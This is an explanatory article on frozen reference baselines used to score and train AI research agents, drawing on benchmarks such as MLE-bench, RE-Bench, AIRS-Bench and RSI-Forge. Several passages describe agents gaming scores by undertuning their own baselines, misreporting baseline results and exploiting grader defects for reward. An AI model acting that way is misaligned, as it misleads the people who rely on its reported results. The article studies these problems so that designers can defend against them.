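# Frozen reference baselines in rewards for AI research agents

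## What a frozen reference baseline is

A frozen reference baseline is a solution or score that the designer of a task fixes before an AI research agent starts and keeps where the agent cannot change it. A research agent writes code, runs experiments and submits a result with little human help. A common way to score that result, whether to measure the agent or to train it, is to calculate how far it beats the baseline. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses the medal thresholds of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, while RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, uses reference solutions.

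The agent works in an environment, which consists of the task description, the files, the compute budget and the grader, the program that scores a submission. In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a pipeline of AI agents to turn published papers into 210 environments. In one of these, the agent has to estimate the state of a simulated weather system from a small set of simulations and noisy observations of half the system's components. It receives a starting solution, which is working code that leaves room for improvement. In this environment, the code applies an ensemble Kalman method, a standard way of correcting simulations with observations. The agent may rewrite the code and test its changes on 160 development instances. After it submits, the grader runs its code on 324 other instances, which come from different simulation conditions, and computes the mean estimation error.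 Those 324 instances are the held-out test set, the data that the designer withholds from the agent and uses only for the final score.

The form of the submission varies by benchmark. In MLE-bench, the agent submits a file of predictions. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), it has ten hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to improve a small language model, and it submits the improved model. In *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), it submits only source code. The agent spends four hours rewriting a training algorithm, then the designers run that code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model.

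### Why a raw score is not enough

Suppose an agent submits a classifier with an accuracy of 0.83. If 80% of the test items belong to one class, always predicting that class scores 0.80. If an off-the-shelf method scores 0.82, the agent has improved on it by one percentage point. On a different dataset, where the best known method reaches 0.60, a score of 0.83 would be very surprising and probably a reason to look for a bug.

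A baseline is the result of a known method, or of a trivial rule, on the same test as the new method. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) defines the strength of a simple baseline as the share of a new method's gain over a trivial predictor that the simple baseline recovers. In the example, the new method gains 0.03 over always guessing the most common class and the off-the-shelf method gains 0.02, so the strength is two thirds, and most of the agent's apparent achievement was available with almost no effort.

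Real scores can be even more misleading. Rank and colleagues tested an unmodified small language model on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and it scored 8.5%, partly because such models often fail to give their answers in the required format. Random guessing gives 25%. An agent that raised this model's score to 20% could truthfully report that it had more than doubled the score, even though the model would still do worse than random guessing.

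Scores from different tasks are also on different scales. Among the ten tasks of Chi and colleagues, one measures the percentage of the time a model picks the better of two answers, so chance is 50 and perfection is 100. Another measures perplexity, roughly how poorly a language model predicts real text, where lower is better and 1 is perfect. The algorithms that came with the two tasks score 74.9 and 53.4, respectively. To tell which algorithm leaves more room for improvement, or to average the two scores meaningfully, we need to know at least what a model with no information would score on each task and what the existing method scores.

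### Why the agent should not supply its own baseline

Having the agent run the baseline itself would be simple, but the agent could then tune the baseline less than its own method. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the best. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control and calls it strong only if it received at least as much tuning care and compute as the new method. An agent can easily break that condition without reporting a false number. For example, it might try forty settings for its own method and reach 0.83, then run the baseline once with default settings and get 0.78. It would report a gain of five points, even though forty settings for the baseline might also have given 0.83.

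Human researchers make this mistake often. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows that a series of published loss functions (the quantities a model minimises in training) appear to beat the standard one when it runs with default settings, but after proper tuning the later ones are about equal to it or worse. Under *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, authors should state how they trained and optimised their baselines. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers it analysed had at least one baseline result significantly worse than one another paper had already published for the same method.

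*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that researchers who propose a training algorithm have total control over the baselines they compare it with, and can weaken those baselines by accident, for instance by choosing a family of learning-rate schedules that happens to suit the new method. It adds that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to produce the most impressive results. This matters more for agents than for people. Human authors have reputations to lose, while an agent whose score is the gap between its method and its own baseline can widen that gap either by improving the method or by running the baseline badly, which is usually easier.

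*AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from work on making GPU code faster. One piece of agent-written code runs 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft and 2.03 times as fast as the baseline that the search improved on. Both figures are correct, so the reported speedup depends on the choice of baseline.

Agents that control other parts of the comparison show a similar tendency. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), The AI Scientist v2, a system that generates research ideas and writes papers, produced 1,000 research ideas with the best published scores in its prompt. Of these, 350 specified benchmarks, with a marked skew towards those with already high published scores, which suggests a preference for easy ones. The system never ran these experiments, so this is evidence about its plans, and high published scores are only a rough sign of an easy benchmark. In *Into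 the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents ran experiments and wrote them up as papers. An automated judge found misreported baseline results in 15 of the 135 papers.

### What "frozen" means

A reference is frozen if the designer fixes it before the agent starts and the agent cannot change it afterwards. A reference score stored in a file the agent can edit is therefore not frozen. Even if the agent cannot reach the reference, a designer who improves it halfway through a study may end up scoring two agents against different references, which makes their scores incomparable. Chen guards against this second problem by keeping the whole measurement protocol in a single file. After the freeze, any proposed change is recorded as a finding and never applied, so the protocol stays the same throughout an experiment lasting weeks.

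Unlike a frozen baseline, the reference in Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch loop moves each time the agent succeeds. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent proposes a change to the code, trains briefly, and keeps the change only if the metric improves. The agent's next change must then beat this new best version. This is a sensible way to search, but measuring the agent's total progress also requires a fixed reference.

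A frozen reference need not be secret, because freezing requires only that the agent can't alter what the grader uses. A designer can give the agent the baseline program as its starting solution and let it read, copy and rewrite it, as long as the grader uses a separate copy. Other designers hide the reference to stop the agent from submitting it as its own work. In the weather environment, Wang and colleagues withhold a reference solution, their implementation of the source paper's method, which is stronger than the starting code and serves as a comparison.

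### Three things a designer can freeze

The simplest frozen baseline is a stored number. In the weather environment, the designers measured an error of 1.786 for the starting solution and 1.390 for their version of the paper's method. They also set a target of 1.156, based on a bound or an idealised solution that the agent may be unable to reach. An agent whose code has an error of 1.300 has beaten the published method but missed the target. The grader can establish this with simple arithmetic. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, uses such numbers as pass marks. On its optimisation steps, the agent's code must reach the speedup of the designer's reference solution, which ranges from 1.2 to 37.6 times across steps.

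A stored number takes little compute to reuse, but it depends on the conditions under which someone measured it. This hardly matters for accuracy on a fixed test set, but it matters a great deal for running time, since a program that takes 100 seconds on one machine may take 70 on another. The designer can then freeze code instead and have the grader rerun it for every submission. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 32 scientific programs that agents must speed up, such as a simulation of the air flowing around a wing section. After the agent submits, the grader rebuilds its version and times it alternately with the unmodified program, so that a slow machine affects both. Both run in the same private sandbox, an isolated space that the agent cannot enter. The score is the fraction of the running time that the agent saved, so a program that now takes half as long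 earns 0.5.

A designer may also freeze an answer file or a trained model that the grader uses for checking. The familiar case is an answer file, a list of correct labels that the grader compares with the agent's predictions. In the airflow task, the public test checks the output against reference solutions so that an agent cannot gain speed by skipping part of the calculation. The agent has to match these solutions, and the baseline it has to beat is separate. Designers use a trained model when no correct answer exists. To score creative writing, Rank and colleagues use GPT-5-mini as a judge to compare text from the agent's model with text from a fixed opponent, the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Both models are part of the reference. Freezing a model takes more care than freezing a number, because the judge's provider could replace it without notice under the same name, which would change the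 standard without changing any file in the environment.

Whichever object the designer freezes, the agent cannot weaken the comparison by leaving the baseline untuned, swapping it for a worse one or misreporting its score. The only honest way left for the agent to raise its own score is to produce a better result. However, the comparison depends on how well the designer prepared the reference, and it can become outdated. A carelessly tuned reference inflates the score of every agent compared with it, and a reference that was hard to beat one year stays the same when better methods arrive the next. Lee and colleagues sort benchmarks for research agents by the kind of anchor they grade against (published results, recorded human performance or reference solutions), and observe that each kind exists because a human has already done the work. A designer therefore has no earlier answer to freeze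 for a question that nobody has answered yet.

### Evaluating an agent and training it

The same score can serve two purposes. In an evaluation, the designer runs the agent and records its score. This doesn't change the agent's underlying model, and a flaw in the reference misleads the people who read the result.

In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward: a number that the training process uses to change the model, so that behaviour which earned a high reward becomes more likely. A common recipe is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *MiroThinker* (2025) applies to an agent that looks up information. The model makes several attempts at the same task, the training process computes the average reward of the group, and it pushes the model towards the attempts above the average and away from those below. (Textbooks often call that average a "baseline" too. Here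 the word always refers to the comparison that the task designer supplies.)

Suppose four attempts reach accuracies of 0.79, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83, and the reward is the gain over a frozen reference of 0.80. The rewards are −0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.03, with an average of 0.01, and training favours the last two attempts, as it should. Now suppose each attempt runs its own baseline. Three run it properly and get 0.80, but the weakest attempt leaves it untuned and gets 0.70. Its reward rises to 0.09, which raises the average to 0.035 and leaves the other three attempts below it. Training now favours the attempt with the worst method and the worst baseline. A frozen reference subtracts the same amount from all four accuracies, so a slightly wrong reference would do no harm here, though it does under other reward rules, such as rewarding only gains above a threshold.

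Chen makes the general point that in a loop that keeps or discards code, the measurement is also the reward signal, so the agent learns to produce whatever the measurement rewards, including results that exploit its defects. An agent may get only one or a few chances to stumble on a flaw during an evaluation, but training gives it thousands and reinforces whatever earned a high reward.

Some published work uses fixed references for training. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes reinforcement learning environments in which the reward depends on where the agent's result falls between the value of a fixed default policy and the value of the optimal solution. A solver computes both values before the agent sees anything. In *LegoEnv* (2026), the programs that check whether an agent completed a task also supply the training reward. The reward kept rising after the pass rate had flattened,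 which *LegoEnv* attributes to the model fitting its training environments after it had learned what transfers.

Neither is about research agents in the sense used here. The published cases that are about such agents are mostly evaluations, even where the designers have training in mind. Chi and colleagues call a benchmark like theirs a natural environment for reinforcement learning. They chose a graded score over a plain win or loss partly because most submissions lose on most tasks, and a win-or-loss reward would be the same for every losing submission. In their experiments, however, they only score existing agents. Wang and colleagues let each agent inherit its own earlier code and notes over three sessions, which can look like learning, but they kept the models' weights fixed and did not train on records of the sessions. An agent leaving a frozen reference alone under such conditions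 is weak evidence about how it would behave after training on the score.

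## Choosing the reference and tuning it

Designers usually take a reference from one of four places: the leaderboard of a human competition, a solution they wrote themselves, the best score in the published literature, or a published method reimplemented inside the environment. The choice affects how hard the reference is to beat, how much it costs, and who can vouch for it.

### A human leaderboard

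During a Kaggle competition, a public leaderboard ranks teams' predictions on part of the test data. The final ranking comes from a private leaderboard, which uses the rest. Chan and colleagues found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, so MLE-bench uses the private one. Its frozen reference is a copy of each competition's private leaderboard, saved between May and August 2024. The grader scores an agent's predictions and compares the score with the saved leaderboard to determine which medal the agent would have won.

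MLE-bench started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions and dropped the "Community Competitions", which Kaggle vets less strictly. Manual screening cut the remaining 586 to 75. At least two machine learning engineers checked each of these, asking, among other things, whether winning a medal takes skills that still matter in machine learning, whether the description contains everything an entrant needs, and whether they could compute the metric on their own machines. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time: under two hours for 22 of the competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15.

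The medal rule is Kaggle's own, and it depends on how many teams entered:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

The extra 0.2% adds one gold medal for every 500 teams. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) calculates that a competition with 500 teams has 11 gold medals and one with 5,000 has 20. The share of teams that win gold falls as the field grows, from 10% with 100 teams to about 4% with 249 and 0.4% with 5,000. Chan and colleagues rely on the rule to make a medal represent a similar achievement in every competition. That works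 if most of the extra teams in a large competition are casual entrants, which is plausible but hard to check from a ranking.

In the competition *Detecting Insults in Social Commentary*, the agent gets 3,947 labelled comments and has to score 2,235 others by how likely they are to be insults. The metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen insult gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Guessing gives 0.5. Only 50 teams entered, according to Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *MLE-World*, so gold goes to the top five, silver to the next five and bronze to the next ten. *MLZero* (2025) lists the cut-offs as 0.8332 for gold, 0.8231 for silver and 0.7911 for bronze, with a median of 0.7784. An agent that reaches 0.82 would win bronze and miss silver by 0.0031. Chan and colleagues could use the original test labels because the organisers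 had released them, but for many other competitions they had to make a new test set from the training data.

A leaderboard doesn't provide a zero point, so *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) pairs the gold cut-off with the score of a "do-nothing" submission. For AUC, that score is 0.5. For metrics without an obvious value, it runs a trivial submission through the competition's own grader, for example one that predicts the overall class frequencies for every item. On the insults task, the median team scored 84% of the way from guessing to gold, so all the medals fall within the last sixth of the scale.

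How much a medal demands varies a great deal between competitions. In the cut-offs below, which come from *MLZero* except for the December 2021 row, a higher score is always better:

| Competition | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting Insults | 0.8332 | 0.8231 | 0.7911 | 0.7784 |
| Toxic Comment Classification | 0.9874 | 0.9867 | 0.9864 | 0.9808 |
| Aerial Cactus Identification | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9991 |
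| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| Random Acts of Pizza | 0.9791 | 0.7648 | 0.6921 | 0.5996 |

Ko and colleagues point out that 150 teams share a perfect score in the cactus competition, so an agent with 0.99996 wins no medal. For the December 2021 competition, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) lists cut-offs for the three medals that are identical to three decimals and only 0.003 above the median. On their repository page, Chan and colleagues describe that leaderboard and two others, including the one for toxic comments, as crowded. The pizza competition has the opposite pattern, with a jump from 0.7648 to the gold cut-off of 0.9791. Entrants predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, and the same page warns that one data field, the giver's username, gives away the answer. A few human teams may have used that field,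 which would explain the jump. If so, the gold cut-off mostly measures whether an entrant noticed the leak.

Even so, the people who tuned a leaderboard's reference wanted it to be as good as possible, an advantage that a designer can't easily reproduce. The prizes for the 75 competitions came to $1,948,016, about $26,000 each, and entrants often had weeks or months to work. The designer pays only for screening and for rebuilding the graders, and Kaggle vouches for the scores. But a reference exists only where somebody once ran a competition, the winning solutions are often public, and many entrants had older tools than today's agents.

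### The designer's own solution

Without a competition, the designer can write the reference solution. The simplest design uses a single reference point. MLAgentBench, an earlier benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, gives the agent a simple baseline for each of 13 tasks and measures how often the agent improves on it by at least 10%. The difficulty of a 10% improvement depends on the baseline's score. With a baseline accuracy of 0.50, the agent needs 0.55, which may take a few minutes, but with a baseline of 0.95 it would need 1.045, which is impossible.

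RE-Bench, published in 2024 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, scores an agent by how far it gets from the starting solution it receives to the designer's stronger reference solution. It has seven tasks and 71 attempts by human experts, according to the benchmark comparison in *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026).

In this pattern, the strength of the reference depends on the designer's skill and patience. Suppose the starting solution has an accuracy of 0.70 and the designer's reference 0.80. An agent that reaches 0.79 has covered 90% of the gap. If the designer had worked for another week and reached 0.85, the same result would have covered 60%. A weaker starting solution also raises the percentage. If the starting solution had scored 0.60 and the reference 0.80, the agent would have covered 95% of the gap. Since the designer chooses both the starting solution and the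 reference, a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether it is high because the agent is capable or because the designer was lax.

The human attempts partly remedy this by providing a check that doesn't depend on the designer's judgment. With about ten attempts per task, METR can compare its reference with what skilled outsiders achieved. If most of them beat the reference, it is weak. If none come close, it probably contains more work than the time limit allows, and an agent that falls short of it may still be as good as an expert. This check is expensive because someone has to recruit experts and pay them for hours of work on every task, which is probably one reason there are only seven tasks.

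### A published best score

Many research problems that never had a competition have a best published score. Lupidi and colleagues built the 20 tasks of AIRS-Bench around such scores. They started with the leaderboards of PapersWithCode, a site that collected published results by dataset, and kept datasets whose best result dated from 2020 to 2025. For each one, they confirmed the score in the cited paper, checked that the paper used the same metric and data split, and replaced the score if they could find a better one. This gave them about 100 tasks from about 85 papers and datasets. To save compute, they picked the 20 on which agents' average scores and ranking came closest to those on the full set.

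The agent gets the data, the scoring script, one GPU and 24 hours, but no starting solution, published score or description of the method behind that score.

A published score is cheap, because the designer only has to verify a number. One might also expect it to be the hardest reference to beat, since by definition nobody has reported anything better. In fact, at least one agent run beat it on four of the 20 tasks, and how the agents did this says a lot about the references:

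- On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the published accuracy of 90.5% came from fine-tuning a single standard language model, RoBERTa. The agent fine-tuned two models, trained a small classifier to combine their outputs, and reached 93.1%.
- On rating how similar two sentences are, the published method (a correlation of 0.85) was again a single fine-tuned model, this time with a new loss function. The agent averaged three models and reached 0.89.
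- On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the published accuracy of 0.85 dated from 2020. The agent fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer model, in the ordinary way and reached 0.88.
- On forecasting demand for ride-sharing, the published error of 1.185 came from a general forecasting model that its authors had not fine-tuned on that dataset. The agent trained a small network on the data and got the error down to 1.153.

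The agents got these wins by combining several models, using a newer one, or training on data that the published model had not trained on, none of which required a new idea. People usually publish a score to support some other point, such as that a loss function helps or that a general model works without fine-tuning, and they stop improving the score once they have made that point. On a dataset that few people use, the "best published score" may come from the only serious attempt.

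No agent reached the published score on the other 16 tasks. Some of those scores are probably just strong, but others may be out of reach for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. Lupidi and colleagues suspect that some tasks needed more time or compute than they allowed, and the pretrained models they stored for the agents date from 2021 or earlier. Yet the reference score of 0.942 on a set of maths word problems comes from a recent paper about large language models. A reward that depended on passing 0.942 might stay at zero however well the agent worked, which would leave no signal to train on.

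The original authors and their reviewers vouch for a published score. Lupidi and colleagues confirmed that they had copied it correctly, but did not rerun the method to check it. They also say the best result has become harder to track because so many papers are published, experiments on large models are costly to reproduce, and there is no shared place to record results.

### A published method, rebuilt inside the environment

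The designer can avoid this mismatch by reimplementing a published method in the environment and scoring it with the grader that will score the agent. Doing this by hand for hundreds of papers would take years. Wang and colleagues had AI agents do it, using Claude Opus 5 for 180 environments and GPT-5.6-sol for another 30. The details below concern the 180 Claude Opus 5 environments.

They screened 10,800 recent papers. A paper qualified if it had a number to improve in a clear direction, a measured baseline, a metric that a deterministic script can compute, a method that fits the compute budget, room for improvement and a licence that permits redistribution. They started work on 213 of the 2,117 papers that qualified and stopped when they had 180 finished environments. Fourteen attempts failed during design, one during the build, nine while reproducing the paper's method and nine in the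 final end-to-end test. Since they chose when to stop, these figures don't show how many of the remaining papers would have worked.

Three agents with different information do the work. The author agent reads the paper and builds the instructions, starting solution, grader, development data and test data. It also implements the paper's method, but only for preliminary checks. Because it wrote the test cases, it could fit its implementation to them, even by accident, so its score would be an unreliable reference.

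The reference is the reproducer agent's score on the test data. This agent receives the paper, along with the instructions, the development data and the grader for those data that a solver would see. It has no access to the author agent's implementation, the construction history, the test data or the target score, and it submits through the same interface as any solver. The reviewer agent works in a separate context from the author agent. It reads the instructions, the code and the check results, and must approve the environment at every stage. If a check fails, the author agent has at most three attempts per stage to repair the environment before the pipeline rejects it.

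Of the 180 environments that passed, 79% had needed repairs after failing at least one check: 53% during design, 45% during the build, 21% during reproduction and 20% in the final test. Wang and colleagues also had a model classify the defects. In 66% of the repair passages, a check could not detect the failure it was meant to catch. In 54%, a check inspected a different copy of the code, and in 37% an agent could raise its score without doing the intended work. The categories overlap, and no person verified them. Even so, a strong model's first draft of an environment seems usually to contain a fault, and a designer who works alone should probably expect the same.

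Each accepted environment took a median of 170 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), although nearly all of the input was text that the model had already processed and could read from a cache. The author agent used about 82% of the tokens, the reviewer 14%, and the reproducer, which produced the reference, 3%. Doubling the reproducer's tokens would therefore have raised the total by only about 3%.

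### Why an undertuned reference makes reward cheap

If a designer undertunes the reference, the agent can earn reward by doing the tuning the designer skipped. Suppose a method's accuracy across reasonable settings averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A single setting then gives 0.80 on average, the best of ten gives about 0.815, and the best of forty gives about 0.822. An agent that tries forty settings of the same method therefore beats a one-trial reference by about 0.022 on average and a ten-trial reference by about 0.006, but has no average advantage over a forty-trial reference.

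The effect is larger if the reward depends only on whether the agent wins. Suppose the agent tries *a* settings of the method, the designer tried *r*, and each side submits its best. Each of the *a* + *r* trials is equally likely to be the best, so the agent wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *r*). With forty trials against one, it wins 98% of the time, and with forty against ten, it wins 80%. When both sides have forty trials, the agent still wins half the time without any new idea. To bring this down to 10%, the designer would need 360 trials or would have to require a win by some margin.

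If nearly every attempt passes, an attempt with a new method gets the same reward as one that ran a short parameter sweep, so training can't favour the better one. Rewarding the size of the gain avoids this, as in the earlier example with four attempts.

Wang and colleagues give some evidence on how often this happens. They ran four models on 120 of the environments, with three sessions each, and at least one model beat the reproduced method in 68. On a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and the target scores 1, the median reference scored 0.46 in the environments where a model won and 0.76 where none did. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four, won in 24 environments.

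A low reference isn't necessarily undertuned, though. The paper's method may just be far from the best possible. When Wang and colleagues had a model label what happened in the winning sessions, it found work beyond parameter tuning in 95% of them. This suggests that few wins came from tuning alone, but the measure is loose because the labels include work like repairing a solution that didn't run, and no person checked them. Tuning appeared in 77% of Claude Haiku 4.5's winning sessions and in 34% of Claude Opus 5's. Nobody has tested this directly by tuning the 68 beaten references for as long as the agents worked and counting how many wins remain.

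### Giving the reference the agent's budget

An obvious rule is to give the reference the same budget as the agent, but "budget" can mean several things. Wang and colleagues held the reproducer agent to the compute budget for a solver's submission, which limits how much computation the finished method may use when it runs. Solvers had a separate time limit for developing the method, up to 60 minutes per session over three sessions, with no fixed limit on how often they could test their code on the development data. A reproduction can therefore stay within the compute budget and still have had far fewer trials than the agents it will be compared with.

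When tuning the reference, matching the number of trials probably matters more than matching the hardware. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt, and in 34.1% when any of eight attempts could count. GPT-4o went from 8.7% to 11.8% when they raised its time limit from 24 to 100 hours. Changing the hardware made no clear difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and they found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. These are models from 2024, and newer agents may make better use of hardware.

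The designer should also choose the reference's settings using only the development data, because that is all the agent has. Choosing them on the test data would inflate the reference's score. If luck moves each test score by about 0.005, the best of forty equally good settings will look about 0.011 better than it is. An agent that can't see the test scores can't expect the same boost.

During training, the agent may attempt the same task thousands of times, and the designer can't match that when tuning the reference. But tuning has diminishing returns. In the example above, going from one trial to ten adds 0.015, from ten to forty adds 0.006, and from forty to eighty adds less than 0.003. It is reasonable to spend at least the agent's budget for one attempt on tuning, and to continue until the best score stops improving.

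The four AIRS-Bench wins came from steps that any competent practitioner might try on the first day, and testing forty settings of a single RoBERTa model would not have covered them. A reference for such a task should include the ordinary improvements, such as a current pretrained model, training on the available data and averaging several models, so that the agent isn't rewarded for routine work.

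### Testing the designer's work with an independent reproduction

Designers who tune their own reference have trouble noticing what they left out, because they already know which settings work, what the instructions were supposed to mean and where the test data came from. A person or agent without that knowledge, working only from the solver's materials and a description of the method, will find those gaps. If they can't get the method to work, the instructions may be incomplete or the compute budget too small. If their version scores much higher than the designer's, the reference was undertuned. If it scores much lower, the designer's version may rely on something that solvers can't know.

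Wang and colleagues' pipeline requires the reproduction to beat the starting solution, which proves that improvement is possible within the limits of the environment. This stage stopped nine environments and forced repairs in about a fifth of those that eventually passed. However, it is a weak test of tuning, because a reproduction that recovers only half of what the paper's method could achieve passes as long as it beats the starting code. The pipeline also does not require the reproduction to come close to the paper's reported result. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because the environment is usually a smaller version of the original problem.

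Wang and colleagues note that their three agents run on the same model, so separate contexts don't guarantee separate errors. If Claude Opus 5 tends to misread a certain kind of formula, the author and reproducer agents may both misread it and agree. In the solver runs, some agents also submitted a final version that scored worse than one they had saved earlier. If a reproducer does the same, the reference will be weaker than the best version it saved. The designer can prevent this by scoring every saved version on the development data and keeping the best.

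### What the experts criticised

Specialists with doctorates in the relevant fields reviewed 90 of the 180 environments, one specialist per environment, and scored each on nine criteria from 1 to 5. Three AI judges scored the same environments. The experts' highest and lowest marks were:

| Criterion | Experts | AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room to improve on the starting solution | 4.81 | 4.89 |
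| Score separates good attempts from poor ones | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| Resistance to shortcuts | 4.09 | 4.67 |
| Faithfulness to the source paper | 3.72 | 4.22 |
| Resistance to saturation | 3.09 | 3.98 |

A task is saturated when one idea exhausts it. In the scoring guide, a 1 means that one change takes most of the range, and a 3 means that the first change is worth making and more remains. The average task is barely above the middle. One expert gave the lowest mark after a search method that came with the environment covered about 69% of the distance to the target in roughly five minutes of processor time. An agent could get most of the available score there by running something it already had, so a reference placed below that point is of very little use. The AI judges also scored 34 hand-built tasks from RSI-Exam and rated them higher on this criterion than the environments from the pipeline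 (4.41 against 3.98), but much lower on whether the score separates good attempts from poor ones (2.64 against 4.65).

The experts' lower marks for faithfulness mostly concerned simplifications the author agent made to fit the compute budget. A faithfulness score of 3 means that the environment is related to the paper but the hard part is missing. One source paper used recordings of brain activity to decode what people were looking at or hearing about. Its environment kept the question but replaced the recordings with small synthetic arrays and the paper's neural network with a simple linear model of the brain. The expert gave the environment a 2, while the AI judges averaged 4.5. An agent that beats the reference there has done so on synthetic data, so we can learn little about brain recordings from its result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that beating a reproduced method doesn't establish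 an advance on the original problem.

The experts, unlike the AI judges, could see how well the solver agents had done, which may explain part of the gap on saturation. Each environment had only one expert, so how much experts would disagree with each other is unknown. But the two criteria on which the experts were harshest are also hard to check with a script. The pipeline could automatically test whether the reference beats the starting solution, but it took someone who knew the field to judge whether the problem is still the paper's problem, or whether a single trick solves it.

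### A procedure for accepting a reference

A designer could accept or reject a candidate reference as follows:

1. Record where the reference comes from, and check that its metric and data split match those of the environment. If they don't, rerun the method instead of copying the score.
2. Score a do-nothing submission and the starting solution with the final grader. Reject the reference unless it beats both by more than the variation between repeated runs.
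3. Tune the reference on the development data only, with at least the working time and the number of trials that the agent will get. Include a current pretrained model and the other routine improvements. Log every trial, and continue until the best score stops moving.
4. Have a person or agent who has not seen the reference code, the test data or the target score rebuild the method from the instructions, preferably with a different model from the one that built the environment. Investigate any large difference, and keep the better version.
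5. Spend an hour trying to beat the reference with an off-the-shelf search from the starting solution. If that covers most of the distance, strengthen the reference or redesign the task.
6. Ask someone who knows the field whether the hard part of the problem is still there, and whether they can name one idea that would solve it.
7. Store the code, the settings, the tuning log and the score together, and make no further changes once the first agent has started.

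## Measuring the reference under the agent's conditions

A reference score can be correct when the designer freezes it and still mislead later, because the grader compares it with the result of an agent that works months afterwards, perhaps on another machine, with newer software and a different time limit. Any of these differences can raise or lower the agent's score, and the grader will attribute the change to the agent's work.

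### A running time from an old machine

Suppose the task is to speed up a program. The designer times the original at 100 seconds and stores that number. A year later the grader runs on a newer machine, where the same program takes 60 seconds. An agent that submits the program unchanged now appears to have made it 100/60 = 1.67 times as fast. If the reward is the fraction of running time saved, as in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the agent earns 0.40 without improving the program. A second agent that makes the program 1.2 times as fast gets it down to 50 seconds and earns 0.50, only 0.10 more than the first.

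The error can also make a real speedup look like a slowdown. If the original program takes 140 seconds on a busy or older machine, and an agent makes it 1.25 times as fast, the new version takes 112 seconds, which is still longer than the frozen reference time.

Accuracy can also depend on the hardware. A trained model's predictions hardly depend on the machine that computes them, but many tasks limit training by the clock. If the designer trained the reference for one hour on an old GPU and the agent gets one hour on a GPU that is 1.67 times as fast, the unchanged training code completes 1.67 times as many steps and will often reach a higher accuracy. A limit on the number of steps would prevent this, but the agent would then gain nothing by making its code more efficient.

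Settings can change a program's speed even on the same machine. Liu and colleagues ran one unchanged version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, under different build and runtime settings, and its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the baseline. Their agents can change such settings, so an agent can earn reward by fixing a poor configuration without touching the algorithm. When they recomputed the scores against a reference in which only the configuration had changed, the 16 agents' average scores, which had ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%, each fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The average loss is small, but the GROMACS result suggests that the loss could be large for a single program.

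### Storing the score or rerunning the code

Rerunning the frozen reference code beside every submission, as Liu and colleagues do, removes most of the hardware problem but has its own costs:

| | Stored score | Code rerun at every grading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | One set of measurements, reused for every submission | The reference's full running time, added to each grading |
| Drift | The number stays the same while machines and libraries change | The reference and the submission change together |
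| Noise | One error, the same for every agent | A new error at every grading |
| Exposure | The agent may learn the number to beat, but not how to reach it | A working copy of the reference has to be available to the grader, where an agent might find it |

Sometimes the decision to rerun the reference depends only on how much compute it takes. Rerunning a program that takes 100 seconds adds very little. If the reference is a training run of up to twelve hours, as it can be in AI4AI-Bench, rerunning it could double the compute used for grading, and training an agent may take thousands of gradings.

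Exposing the reference to the agent matters most when the reference is much better than the starting solution. *SOL-ExecBench*, a 2026 benchmark of GPU programs, gives agents a working program but scores them against a faster, unreleased version. An agent that beats this version scores above 0.5. If a grader reruns such a reference, it has to do so where the agent can't read it.

When the reward depends on running time, rerunning the reference is usually worth the trouble. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) has agents speed up 722 small programs. On each input, the grader runs the original and the agent's version once to warm up and then several times each, and computes the speedup as the original's median time divided by the agent's. It credits that speedup only if a statistical test on the ranks of the times finds a difference at the 10% level, and otherwise records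 a speedup of 1. About one unchanged program in ten would still pass as faster on a given input by chance, but its credited speedup would be tiny because the two medians would be close.

Much published work has been less careful. Budanaz and colleagues cite a study that re-evaluated four benchmarks by timing programs over 30 runs. Only 6.11% of the programs that the benchmarks had labelled as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary implementation.

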